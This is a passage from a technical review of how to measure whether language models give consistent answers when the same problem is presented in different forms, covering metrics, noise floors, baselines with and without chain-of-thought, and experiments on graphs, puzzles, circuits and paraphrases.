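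Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, use a closely related measure. They report the average distance from the centroid, the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all the others. Their maximum values, for a model that switches completely from one answer to another, are about 0.46 with two possible answers and 0.56 with three. These values match the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms, whereas the formula printed in the paper would give about 0.22 and 0.32. Comparing published divergences therefore requires checking the base of the logarithm and whether the values are square roots.

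### Equal accuracy, different answers

Many studies compare input forms by accuracy alone, which does not show whether a model solves the same problems in each form. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems when they are given as CSV and 80 when they are given as JSON, the two sets of solved problems may be identical, or they may share only 60, in which case 40 problems have different outcomes.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this hidden disagreement for paraphrases. They gave 13 models several rewordings of each question from four benchmarks and always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the answers. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on problems from MATH-500 both in the original wording and by majority vote over all wordings, but the two outcomes differed on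 9.7% of the problems, with gains and losses cancelling out.

Faghih and colleagues found that the small Qwen-3 1.7B had no accuracy gap but a mismatch of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They sorted answers on that benchmark into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The model was right only 16.9% of the time, so many of its mismatches may have been switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Human checkers also judged that 2% to 8% of sampled paraphrases were not exactly equivalent to the original questions, which may account for some of the overall disagreement.

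Differences between models' answers also cancel out in overall accuracy. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions in two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

Accuracy scores also don't show whether a model is consistent on the problems it gets wrong. As *POSIX* (2024) points out, a model that repeats one wrong answer under every prompt can have the same spread of accuracies as one that gives a new wrong answer each time. This matters for chain-of-thought because agreement on wrong answers is what distinguishes transcription from convergence on the correct answer.

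### The noise floor

Sampled answers differ from run to run even when the form doesn't change. With the shares above, two runs on the CSV disagree 33.5% of the time and two runs on the JSON 56.5%, an average of 45%. A run on the CSV and a run on the JSON disagree 50.25% of the time, which is 5.25 percentage points above that average. About half the answers therefore change with the switch from CSV to JSON, but nearly all of those changes would have happened without the switch.

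For flip rates, this subtraction is exact. The disagreement between forms minus the average disagreement within them equals

½ Σ_a [P(a) − Q(a)]²

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Distances have a noise floor for a different reason. Experimenters usually estimate the probabilities by counting answers, and two batches of runs on the same prompt will have slightly different counts. If the true shares are those of the CSV, the expected total variation distance between two batches of ten runs each is about 0.16, which is as large as the true distance between the sentence and the CSV. With 100 runs per batch, the floor falls to about 0.05. Using more runs is better than subtracting the floor from a measured distance, which is only an approximation because sampling error inflates large distances less than small ones.

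A permutation test can show whether a difference exceeds the floor. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) describes one in which the researcher samples several responses to the original input and several to the changed one. The researcher compares two distributions, the similarities among responses to the original input (the null distribution) and the similarities between the two groups, then randomly shuffles the two sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) reports an effect size alongside the p-value, which is useful because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs.

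The floor can be high. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt that asks for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each version 100 times. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 33.7% of the variance in their number. The choice of prompt explained only 4.2% of the variance in number. Questions with one right answer should leave less room for such variation, but setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove it. When Ariel and colleagues sent 20 prompts twice to a commercial model at temperature zero, 3 of them got a short answer one time and a long answer the other.

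Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance, but not whether the new form matters more than any other harmless edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore use paraphrases as a second baseline. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the 14.1% it changed when they only paraphrased a sentence. In their reanalysis of an earlier study of clinical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests for an effect of gender or style remained significant against a paraphrase baseline.

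For input representations, the equivalent question is whether a model's answers to prose and to a table differ more than its answers to two wordings of the prose. Yang and colleagues match their paraphrases to the targeted edit by the share of tokens changed, which would be hard here because turning a sentence into JSON changes almost every token. Yang and colleagues also found that divergences computed from probabilities detected effects far more reliably than flip rates. A fall in the probability of "apples" from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change, but it leaves the most frequent answer the same.

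### Agreement that comes from accuracy

Accurate answers agree with each other. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of two forms and its mistakes fall at random, it will be right in both forms on 81% of the problems. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use this example to explain error consistency, an existing measure that subtracts such agreement. Let c_obs be the share of problems on which both answers are right or both are wrong. For accuracies A₁ and A₂, the share expected by chance is

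c_exp = A₁A₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)

and error consistency is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose chain-of-thought raises accuracy from 60% to 95% in both forms, and mistakes in one form are independent of mistakes in the other, both before and after. The share of problems with the same outcome in both forms rises from 52% to 90.5%, but error consistency stays at zero. Higher accuracy explains the whole increase, without assuming that the model reads the two forms in the same way. Users still benefit because they see fewer contradictory answers.

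Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement. A model that answers every question wrongly, and differently in each form, would get a perfect score. The replacement that Goel and colleagues propose, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, counts agreement only on the same option and uses the model's probabilities. Observed agreement is the average over all questions of Σ_a P(a)Q(a). For questions with C options, the agreement expected by chance is

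c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(C − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the correct option. The final score has the same form as k.

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used CAPA, which was designed to compare different models, to compare each model with itself across 20 languages. This is close to comparing input representations. A model's agreement across languages rose with its size and accuracy, even after CAPA's correction. One model's answers in two languages also agreed more than two models' answers in the same language.

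An example in their appendix shows how much the measures can differ. Two sets of answers to six three-option questions are both correct on five and give different wrong answers on the sixth. Plain agreement is 0.83 and error consistency is 1. Mishra and colleagues calculate a CAPA of 0.45, but they leave out chance agreement on wrong options. The full formula gives 0.43.

CAPA does not measure uniformity, however. In another of their examples, the options for each question have probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the correct option has 0.50. If a model gave exactly these probabilities in both languages, the total variation distance would be zero, but CAPA would be only 0.13, because two random draws from the same spread-out distribution often differ. A distance measures how alike the distributions are, and a chance-corrected score helps to explain why. An experiment on chain-of-thought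 needs both, along with the accuracy in each form.

### From text to answers

All these measures apply only after someone has extracted an answer from the model's output. One shortcut is to compare the texts directly, by shared words or by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). This favours prompts that impose a template, because shared boilerplate counts as agreement. The direct answers "apples" and "plums" have no words in common, but inside the greengrocer's template ("The largest count is ...") they share five words of seven, which raises the measured similarity from 0 to 0.71.

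Embeddings may not solve the problem. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* assumes that distances between embeddings follow human judgements of similarity, and a person might well judge the two templated responses similar. Length can also affect automatic text scores. In Haase and colleagues' bottle experiment, longer ideas tended to get higher originality scores, with a correlation of 0.35.

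It is safer to extract the final answer and ignore the rest, but the extraction rule must suit the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a mismatch in its own scoring. The study tested five models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The scorer accepted an answer only if the response, or its last line, began with the right letter. Average accuracy was 79.6% with ordinary prompts but 14.2% with a chain-of-thought prompt, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models had put the letter inside a sentence. A second rule, which searched the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is", raised accuracy to 75.5%, closing about 94% of the gap.

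A faulty scorer can make answers look more or less uniform than they are. If it can't parse most answers in both forms and labels them all "no answer", the two forms will look almost identical. If it fails more often in one form, it creates a false difference between them. Unreadable answers should therefore have their own category, and the results should include their share in each form.

### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

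Researchers measure what chain-of-thought adds by comparing it with a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them the model could still write out steps in the direct condition. Most researchers had asked for the answer, shown examples with answers alone, or posed the question without further instruction.

Ariel and colleagues call this kind of direct answer the requested baseline. In their forced baseline, the experimenter instead writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after 16 more tokens. For the greengrocer, the reply would start with "Answer:" and have room for "apples" but not for a comparison of the counts. A model's gain from chain-of-thought is its accuracy with steps minus its accuracy in one of the two baselines.

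The main panel consisted of 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. Each model answered every question with chain-of-thought and in both baselines, under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied the instructions and layout. The researchers used another 24 templates to check the results. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. A fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers held it back until they had finished all other analyses. HotpotQA answers can be long names, so the forced baseline allowed 64 tokens for them.

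In the requested baseline, the models gave answers longer than 16 tokens to 43% of the questions in each of GSM8K and MATH-500, and to 32% in BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. Models gave such answers more often on questions that other models found hard.

The long answers acted much like chain-of-thought. On MATH-500 they were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers on the same questions. Short requested answers scored close to forced ones, at 24.3% and 27.9% respectively. In effect, many models were already using some chain-of-thought in the control condition.

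The choice of baseline made a large difference for the commercial model Qwen4-Max. With its reasoning mode off, it still wrote long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Its gain from chain-of-thought was 2.7 percentage points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. Most of the requested-baseline answers already contained steps, so the smaller gain doesn't show that steps hardly help the model.

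Because models differ in how often they write long answers, the baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of every pair of models. Switching the baseline reversed which model gained more for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Under the same baseline, the results from two random templates differed for only 4% to 8% of pairs. Among six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, switching the baseline reversed 9 of 45 comparisons across the three benchmarks.

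Some published conclusions also depended on the baseline. On MATH-500, larger models gained more from chain-of-thought than smaller ones in 7 of 8 model series under the requested baseline, but in only 4 under the forced one. On GSM8K, putting five examples with only answers before the question lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points within the requested baseline and raised it by 2.87 within the forced one. The examples had cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. The criticism is therefore weaker for older studies such as Wei and colleagues', whose direct prompts contained the same kind of examples.

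The share of long answers also varied across four wordings of the request for a final answer, and accuracy rose and fell with that share. On GSM8K, changing the wording reversed the order of 13% of model pairs under the requested baseline and 1% under the forced baseline.

The researchers propose a simple correction. Let F be a model's accuracy with forced answers, C its accuracy with chain-of-thought, and w its share of long requested answers. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the requested accuracy is

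R = (1 − w)F + wC

and therefore

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. Across the panel, the correction reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 of 406 to 24 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, where the corrected gains misordered 88 pairs and the uncorrected ones 84. Chain-of-thought added little there, with a median gain of 0.7 points, and the baselines still disagreed on 21% of pairs. But only about 20% of the long answers contained a step towards the answer, compared with 44% to 68% on the other benchmarks, so length was a poor sign of reasoning. Anyone applying the correction to a new task, such as questions about tables, should first read some of the long answers.

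The study used two scoring rules throughout. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the required format, a LaTeX box. Content scoring also credits correct answers written in other ways. Human raters checked a sample of the answers that only content scoring had accepted and agreed with it in 98.1% of cases. The share of reversed pairs was similar under both rules, but individual gains could depend heavily on which rule was used. On BIG-Bench Hard, the forced accuracy of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was 19.8% under strict scoring and 65.8% under content scoring, because the model often wrote the right option in an unexpected notation. Its gain from chain-of-thought was therefore 69.1 points under strict scoring and 26.4 under content scoring. A study of uniformity should use content scoring, because otherwise a model may seem to answer a table and a sentence differently when only its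 notation has changed.

### From accuracy to uniformity

Ariel and colleagues measured accuracy and varied the prompt templates, not the form of the problem, so the following points about uniformity are inferences from their results. If the model already writes out steps in the direct condition, those steps already have some of their effect on uniformity there, and the comparison underestimates the effect of chain-of-thought. If the model writes more steps for some representations than for others, the comparison can either underestimate or overestimate the effect.

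The greengrocer's list illustrates the size of the problem. As in the earlier calculation, the forced probabilities of "apples" are 0.80 for the CSV and 0.55 for the JSON, and with the templated prompt they are 0.9465 and 0.8995. The distance falls from 0.250 to 0.047, so the true effect is 0.203. Now suppose a researcher uses the requested baseline instead, and long requested answers follow the same distribution as answers with the template.

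| Long answers with CSV | Long answers with JSON | Distance in the requested baseline | Measured effect of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.169 | 0.122 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.070 | 0.023 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.268 | 0.221 |

If the model writes long answers equally often for the JSON and the CSV, the measured effect is 1 − w times the true one, as with accuracy. If it writes steps mainly for the JSON, almost all of the measured effect disappears. This case may be the most realistic, since models wrote more long answers on harder questions and an awkward representation makes a question harder. If it writes steps mainly for the CSV, the measured effect is slightly larger than the true one.

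The comparison that would avoid these errors needs four quantities. Let D be the average distance between forms over many problems, and N the noise floor, which is the distance between two equally large batches of runs on the same form. Then

effect of steps = (D_forced − N_forced) − (D_CoT − N_CoT)

Each condition needs its own floor because the two sets of estimates have different amounts of sampling error. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can often read the probabilities of a forced answer directly from the first few tokens, so the floor is close to zero. The probabilities of answers after a reasoning trace have to be estimated from repeated runs. Without subtracting the floor, sampling error would inflate only the chain-of-thought distance and make the steps seem to have less effect than they do. The flip rate is a convenient choice for D because its floor can be subtracted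 exactly.

The templates, the scoring rule and the position of the instruction should be the same in every form. The instruction's position is easy to overlook, but Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving it away from a one-sentence input lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points in five models on two text-classification tasks. Moving it had no clear effect on longer reasoning questions. A third condition with an open prompt such as "Let's think step by step" would separate the effect of a line-by-line template from the effect of writing out steps in general.

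Existing results fall short of this design. Faghih and colleagues, for instance, ran six Qwen 3 models with and without long reasoning. Reasoning reduced the mismatch between paraphrases on average, as the theory of uniform answers predicts. But it also raised accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from convergence on the correct answer. The size of the effect is also unclear, because models with a reasoning switch often keep writing steps when it is off. The same two questions apply to controlled experiments with tables, code and other formats.

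### Whether forcing disturbs the model

One objection to the forced baseline is that, besides removing the steps, it makes the model continue an answer it didn't begin, which may cause unusual behavior. This happened with one model in the panel, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Spontaneous reasoning can't explain the difference, because the model almost never wrote steps when asked for a direct answer, and any steps it did write should have raised the requested score. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B showed a similar pattern, scoring 46.3% and 55.9% respectively.

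These cases seem to be exceptions. In the median model, short requested answers scored within 0.1 percentage points of forced answers to the same questions on MATH-500, though 3.4 points lower on GSM8K. Excluding Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reduced the share of reversed pairs on the two mathematics benchmarks only to about 18%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the baselines still disagreed on 21% of pairs when the researchers restricted forced answers to the permitted options, which removes odd notation. But Ariel and colleagues concede that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

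The forced opening also puts the same words directly before the answer in every form, which might make the answers more alike. If so, the forced distance would be too small, and the comparison would underestimate the effect of steps. No one appears to have tested this with different representations.

Keeping the requested baseline and discarding the long answers instead would disproportionately remove hard questions, and may remove different questions for the CSV than for the JSON. It is better to take the questions with short requested answers in both forms and compare their distance with the forced distance on the same questions. If the two distances agree, forcing has probably done little harm, at least on those questions.

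The forced baseline can't be used when a provider doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply. If a flagship model with this restriction also reasons every time, it can't be tested without written steps. Experiments on such models can compare a templated prompt with the model's usual reasoning, but they can't measure how writing out steps in itself affects uniformity.

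## The same problem in different written forms: controlled experiments

Researchers have written the same graphs, puzzles, logic circuits and counting problems in several forms and compared how well models solve them. In nearly all of these experiments, the models could write steps whatever the form. The results therefore show how much difference between forms remains after the model writes steps, but not how much the steps removed, which would require a second set of answers without steps. None of the six experiments described here both varies the form of a problem and compares runs with and without a line-by-line instruction.

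### Graphs

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with connections (edges) between some of them. Graphs suit these experiments because the same graph can be written in several standard notations and ordinary programs can compute the right answers.

Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Serialization*, gave six models the same graphs in four notations: a plain list of edges, JSON, and code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyG. A small graph with three edges would look roughly like this:

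```
Edge list:  (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4)
JSON:       {"edges": [[1, 2], [1, 3], [2, 4]]}
NetworkX:   G.add_edges_from([(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4)])
PyG:        edge_index = [[1, 1, 2], [2, 3, 4]]
```

The experiment used 49 tasks with 100 graphs each and ran the models at temperature zero. Qwen-7B did best with JSON, solving 34% of the problems. The much larger gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, solved about 88% in every notation except PyG. PyG puts all the starting nodes in one row and all the end nodes in another, so the model has to pair them by position. That may be why it was harder, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

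This comparison doesn't establish that reasoning made gpt-oss-120B more uniform, because the two models also differ in size, developer and training, and gpt-oss-120B always reasoned, at its medium setting. Accuracy also explains part of the contrast. Across the four notations, accuracy on a task had an average standard deviation of 3.45 percentage points for gpt-oss-120B and 5.86 for Qwen-7B. If each model's mistakes fell on random graphs in each notation, with 100 graphs per task, the standard deviation would be about 3.2 points for gpt-oss-120B, at 88% accuracy, and 4.7 for Qwen-7B, at 34%. This is a rough calculation, since accuracy varied between tasks, but it suggests that a good part of gpt-oss-120B's stability comes from being right more often.

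Training for accuracy doesn't always bring stability, however. Herbst and colleagues also tested G1, a pair of Qwen models that other researchers had further trained on graph problems. The standard deviation for G1-7B was 10.51 points, almost twice that of the original Qwen-7B, though mostly because of PyG. G1-7B did best in the notation it had trained on, but one of its successes there depended on a shortcut. The task was to split nodes into two groups, and in the training notation the correct groups always had consecutive numbers, such as nodes 1 to 5 and 6 to 12. Performance fell when the researchers renumbered the nodes to remove this pattern.

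The order of the edges mattered too. A sorted list keeps a node's neighbours together, whereas a shuffled list makes the model search the whole list for them. Shuffling hurt G1 most. A simple line-by-line instruction doesn't solve this problem, because copying a shuffled list line by line produces another shuffled list. To give every version of the graph the same trace, a template would also have to tell the model to sort the edges.

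Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GTA*, compared four forms on 24 kinds of graph problem, from checking whether two nodes are connected to finding the largest flow through a network. The forms were prose, structured text with keywords and indentation, an adjacency matrix (a grid whose entries mark which nodes share an edge) and an adjacency list (each node followed by its neighbours). The accuracies, in percent, were:

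| Model | Prose | Structured text | Matrix | List | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 7.3 |
| Phi-4 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.1 | 63.1 | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 1.9 |
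| o3-mini | 87.4 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 2.8 |

The last three are reasoning models. QwQ-32B has the largest gap, even though it writes long traces. The smallest gaps are for DeepSeek-R1, which solves most of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B, which fails most of them in every form. Each model answered 10,000 instances across the four forms. If these were evenly divided and the outcomes independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for DeepSeek-R1, which is close to the gaps observed.

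Accuracy also differed more between forms on some individual tasks than it did overall. Averaged over the models, accuracy at checking connections in sparse graphs (those with few edges) ranged from 60.5% in the worst form to 89.1% in the best. The matrix tended to work best for dense graphs, prose for sparse ones and structured text for trees, so these differences partly cancel in the overall averages. Xu and colleagues also show cases where a model solves a problem with a graph in one form but fails with the same graph in another. Such cases can occur even when overall accuracy is the same for both forms, as they did with paraphrases.

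One test in *GTA* comes close to measuring what a transcription contributes. Xu and colleagues put all four forms of a graph into a single prompt, so each form came with accurate transcriptions into the other three. Accuracy was lower than with the best single form, falling from 47.6% to 40.3% for GPT-4o and from 44.9% to 34.6% for Phi-4. The longer prompt may have caused the drop, but it seems that a correct copy in the context doesn't automatically help, at least when the model has to reconcile it with other versions.

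*GTA* compares chain-of-thought and ordinary prompts, but only for Phi-4 and only averaged over forms. The chain-of-thought prompt changed Phi-4's accuracy from 53.5% to 52.1% on the easier problems and from 33.0% to 34.2% on the harder ones. The ordinary prompt did not specify a method, so Phi-4 may have written out steps either way. Separating the effects would require an experiment that crosses forms with prompts. Xu and colleagues describe such a benchmark, GraphOmni, which combines seven graph notations with nine prompt schemes.

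### Puzzles and grids

Drawings made of characters are difficult for a different reason. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may merge parts of neighbouring cells, so two rows of equal width can have different numbers of tokens. The columns of the drawing then don't line up in the sequence the model receives.

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better-aligned format helps. It replaced the drawings in six kinds of logic puzzle with comma-separated integers, which divide the tokens more regularly among the cells. In Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands with the right number of bridges. In Galaxies, the solver divides the grid into symmetrical regions. In Undead, the solver places monsters so that the right number are visible in mirrors, and in Pattern, the solver fills in cells to match clues for each row and column. The table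 shows the percentage of the 150 puzzles of each kind that were solved with the drawings and then with the integers.

| Puzzle | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 74.0 → 91.3 | 68.7 → 80.7 | 58.0 → 95.3 |
| Galaxies | 1.3 → 29.3 | 19.3 → 34.7 | 5.3 → 37.3 |
| Undead | 44.0 → 18.0 | 73.3 → 64.7 | 29.3 → 23.3 |
| Pattern | 52.7 → 44.0 | 75.3 → 53.3 | 66.0 → 69.3 |

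The integers helped greatly with Bridges and Galaxies but often hurt with Undead and Pattern. All three models reasoned at length, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged about 34,000 tokens per puzzle when given the drawings. Long traces evidently don't guarantee similar results for two forms of the same puzzle.

In these traces, DeepSeek V3.2 did something like transcription without being told to. Given a Bridges drawing, it typically began by labelling the islands, listing possible connections and writing an equation for each island, then worked from the equations without redrawing the grid. In terms of the earlier bound, the model reduced both forms to the same kind of summary, but probably made more mistakes when it started from the drawing.

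Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in Bridges puzzles is extracting the constraints, not reasoning with them. To test this, they gave the model software tools that kept track of the board. The model solved 40% of 50 hard puzzles without tools, 50% with a full set that reported facts such as how many bridges each island still needed, and 26% with tools that could only make moves and redraw the board. The low score with redrawing fits their explanation, but the gain from 40% to 50% is only five puzzles and could be chance. The full set also calculated new facts rather than just putting the input into another form.

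The researchers also tried adding instructions and worked examples to the prompt. One instruction, which resembles a templated prompt, told the model to count each island's neighbours, make the forced moves, work out what follows and guess only when nothing else is left. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 54% of 100 medium and hard Bridges puzzles with it, compared with 60% without it. None of the additions significantly improved on the original prompt. The model was already reasoning and, judging by its traces, already extracting the islands, so an instruction may have had little to add. All of these tests used drawings, and none asked for a row-by-row copy.

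*TopoBench* has no condition without steps. Its baseline that isn't a reasoning model, Llama 4 Maverick, still produced almost 1,300 tokens per puzzle, probably more than the solutions alone needed. It solved none of the drawn puzzles and at most 3.3% of any kind in the other text formats. Its accuracy is nearly uniform only because it failed almost every puzzle, so the uniformity is of little use as evidence.

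Simpler tasks show more clearly where the reading goes wrong. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked four models which quarter of a grid contained an X. On large grids, the models often gave the wrong position for the X but usually named the right quarter for the position they gave, so the errors came mainly from locating the X rather than from reasoning about its position.

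The best format again depended on the task. Removing the spaces between cells helped models find the X, because the tokenizer could then combine long runs of dots, making the X stand out. In word searches, removing the spaces made accuracy fall faster as the grids grew, because the tokenizer combined letters into arbitrary chunks. Bai and colleagues also replaced the word-search grid with a list of every cell's row, column and letter, equivalent to a perfect cell-by-cell transcription, but this brought no significant improvement.

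Asking for more thorough step-by-step reasoning had little effect on word searches either. The models still skipped possibilities or miscounted positions. In a separate task, in which an X slides across a grid until it hits a wall, asking for the intermediate positions didn't help significantly. Bai and colleagues tested the request for steps and the new formats as separate variations, so the results can't show whether steps reduce the differences between formats.

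The study also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a budget of 16,000 thinking tokens, which keeps the model fixed and is rare in this literature. On the five largest grids, accuracy at finding the correct quarter was 58% with thinking and 61% without it. On a task about distances between letters, accuracy was 16% with thinking and 40% without. Switching off thinking doesn't prevent a model from writing steps in its answer, so even this comparison lacks a baseline that forces the model to answer without them.

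Grid size limits what any line-by-line prompt could do here. If each cell takes one token, a 16,000-token budget can hold a copy of a grid of about 126 by 126 cells, with no room left for the question. The largest grids in the study were 300 by 300.

### Logic circuits in 15 forms

The largest differences come from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*. They generated 100 logic circuits, in which gates such as AND and OR combine inputs of 0 or 1, and described each circuit in 15 forms. The question was how many outputs would change if one input flipped. The table gives percentage accuracy for eleven of the forms.

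| Form | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean formula for each output | 100 | 100 |
| Plan of the gates, layer by layer | 95.0 | 99.2 |
| Netlist (a hardware description) | 92.5 | 100 |
| Prose | 88.8 | 100 |
| Compact gate notation | 83.8 | 85.4 |
| Reverse Polish notation (operators after inputs) | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| Dataflow language | 45.0 | 85.4 |
| Connection matrix | 27.5 | 32.5 |
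| List of constraints | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Partial truth table | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Trace of signal values | 12.5 | 20.4 |

Both models averaged more than 1,000 tokens in every form, so the differences between forms again remained after extensive written reasoning. The experiment had no condition without written reasoning.

Some of these gaps may come from the descriptions rather than the models. Yang and colleagues built all 15 forms from the same circuits and treat them as equivalent, but both models scored 21.25% with the constraint list and again with the partial truth table, which would be an unlikely coincidence if those forms contained all the information needed. The signal traces may also omit necessary information. For GPT-5-chat, every signal-trace prompt had the same number of tokens, which is hard to explain if the prompts named each gate's type and connections. Someone who sees only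 the current signals can't work out what happens when an input flips.

It is safer to compare only the ten forms in which at least one model scored above 70%. Accuracy across these still ranged from 45% to 100% for Qwen3-32B and from 72% to 100% for GPT-5-chat. These gaps are much larger than those in the graph experiments. GPT-5-chat scored 100% in four of the forms, so inability to solve the problem can't explain them.

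Even complete forms can leave the model different amounts of work. The Boolean formulas express each output directly in terms of the inputs, so whoever converts a circuit into that form has already followed the wiring. With a netlist, the model has to do this itself. The choice of target form therefore matters for a templated prompt. If a template makes the model rewrite every circuit as a matrix, its traces might be very similar but its answers equally poor.

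### Different wordings and different languages

Rewording a problem is a milder change than converting it from prose to a matrix, and it is easier to check whether the problem stays the same. In *CombEval*, Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026) used formal specifications to generate counting problems, such as finding the number of ways to arrange certain objects under given rules. They used a fixed template to turn each specification into rather stilted English, then rewrote the problems in more natural language and verified the rewrites with a solver. They tested four models at temperature zero on 300 pairs of template and rewritten versions.

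Zhou and colleagues report how often a model solved each wording and how often it solved both. These figures can be used to calculate the share of pairs in which the model solved only one wording, which is the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the share with both right. They also give error consistency, which measures agreement beyond that expected from accuracy alone.

| Model | Template right | Rewrite right | Both right | Different outcomes | Error consistency |
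|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 15.0% | 0.53 |
| gpt-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% | 14.0% | 0.54 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview-thinking | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.61 |
| gpt-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 3.5% | 0.71 |

For gpt-5.5, Zhou and colleagues stress that requiring both answers to be right lowers accuracy by only 0.76 percentage points compared with the template alone. This drop counts only the pairs that the model solved in the template wording and failed in the rewrite. In another 2.7% of pairs, the model failed the template and solved the rewrite, so the outcome changed in 3.5% of pairs overall, the figure in the table. This is still low, and much lower than for DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-5.1, which have similar totals for the two wordings but different outcomes in about one pair in seven.

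The models could write up to 4,096 tokens, and no condition in the experiment prevented them from writing intermediate steps. A second setting asked for Python code instead of an answer, which changes how the problem is solved but still lets the models write out steps. The results therefore measure the models' consistency only when they can work through a problem.

A change of language alters the wording more, and translation into English serves the same purpose as transcription. Suppose the greengrocer's list is in German. A model that first writes "14 apples, 9 pears, 11 plums" has produced the same text it would copy from the English list, and if it answers from that text alone, the two answers should agree. If the model reasons in German instead, the difference between the inputs remains at every step.

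Translation is riskier than copying a CSV because the model has to interpret the words. "Birnen" can mean pears or light bulbs, and only the apples and plums next to it show which is meant. The original text also stays in the context after the translation and may keep influencing the answer. Yang and colleagues cite work by Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a model paid more attention to causes when the prompt was in Chinese and divided its attention more evenly between causes and effects when the prompt was in English.

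To test the effect of translation, a researcher would need to pose the same problems in several languages and collect forced answers, answers after a trace in the question's language, and answers after a trace in English. If a common language helps, English traces should make answers agree across languages more often than traces in the question's language do. But many models were trained on far more English than any other language, so English traces could also make them more accurate. Mishra and colleagues found that agreement across languages rises with accuracy, so the comparison would need a correction for accuracy, such as error consistency.

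### Stronger models, written steps and accuracy

Across the experiments, the best form depends on the task and the model, and large differences between forms can persist even with long reasoning traces. Strong models tend to be more uniform across forms than mid-range models. The weakest models can also look uniform, because they fail in every form.

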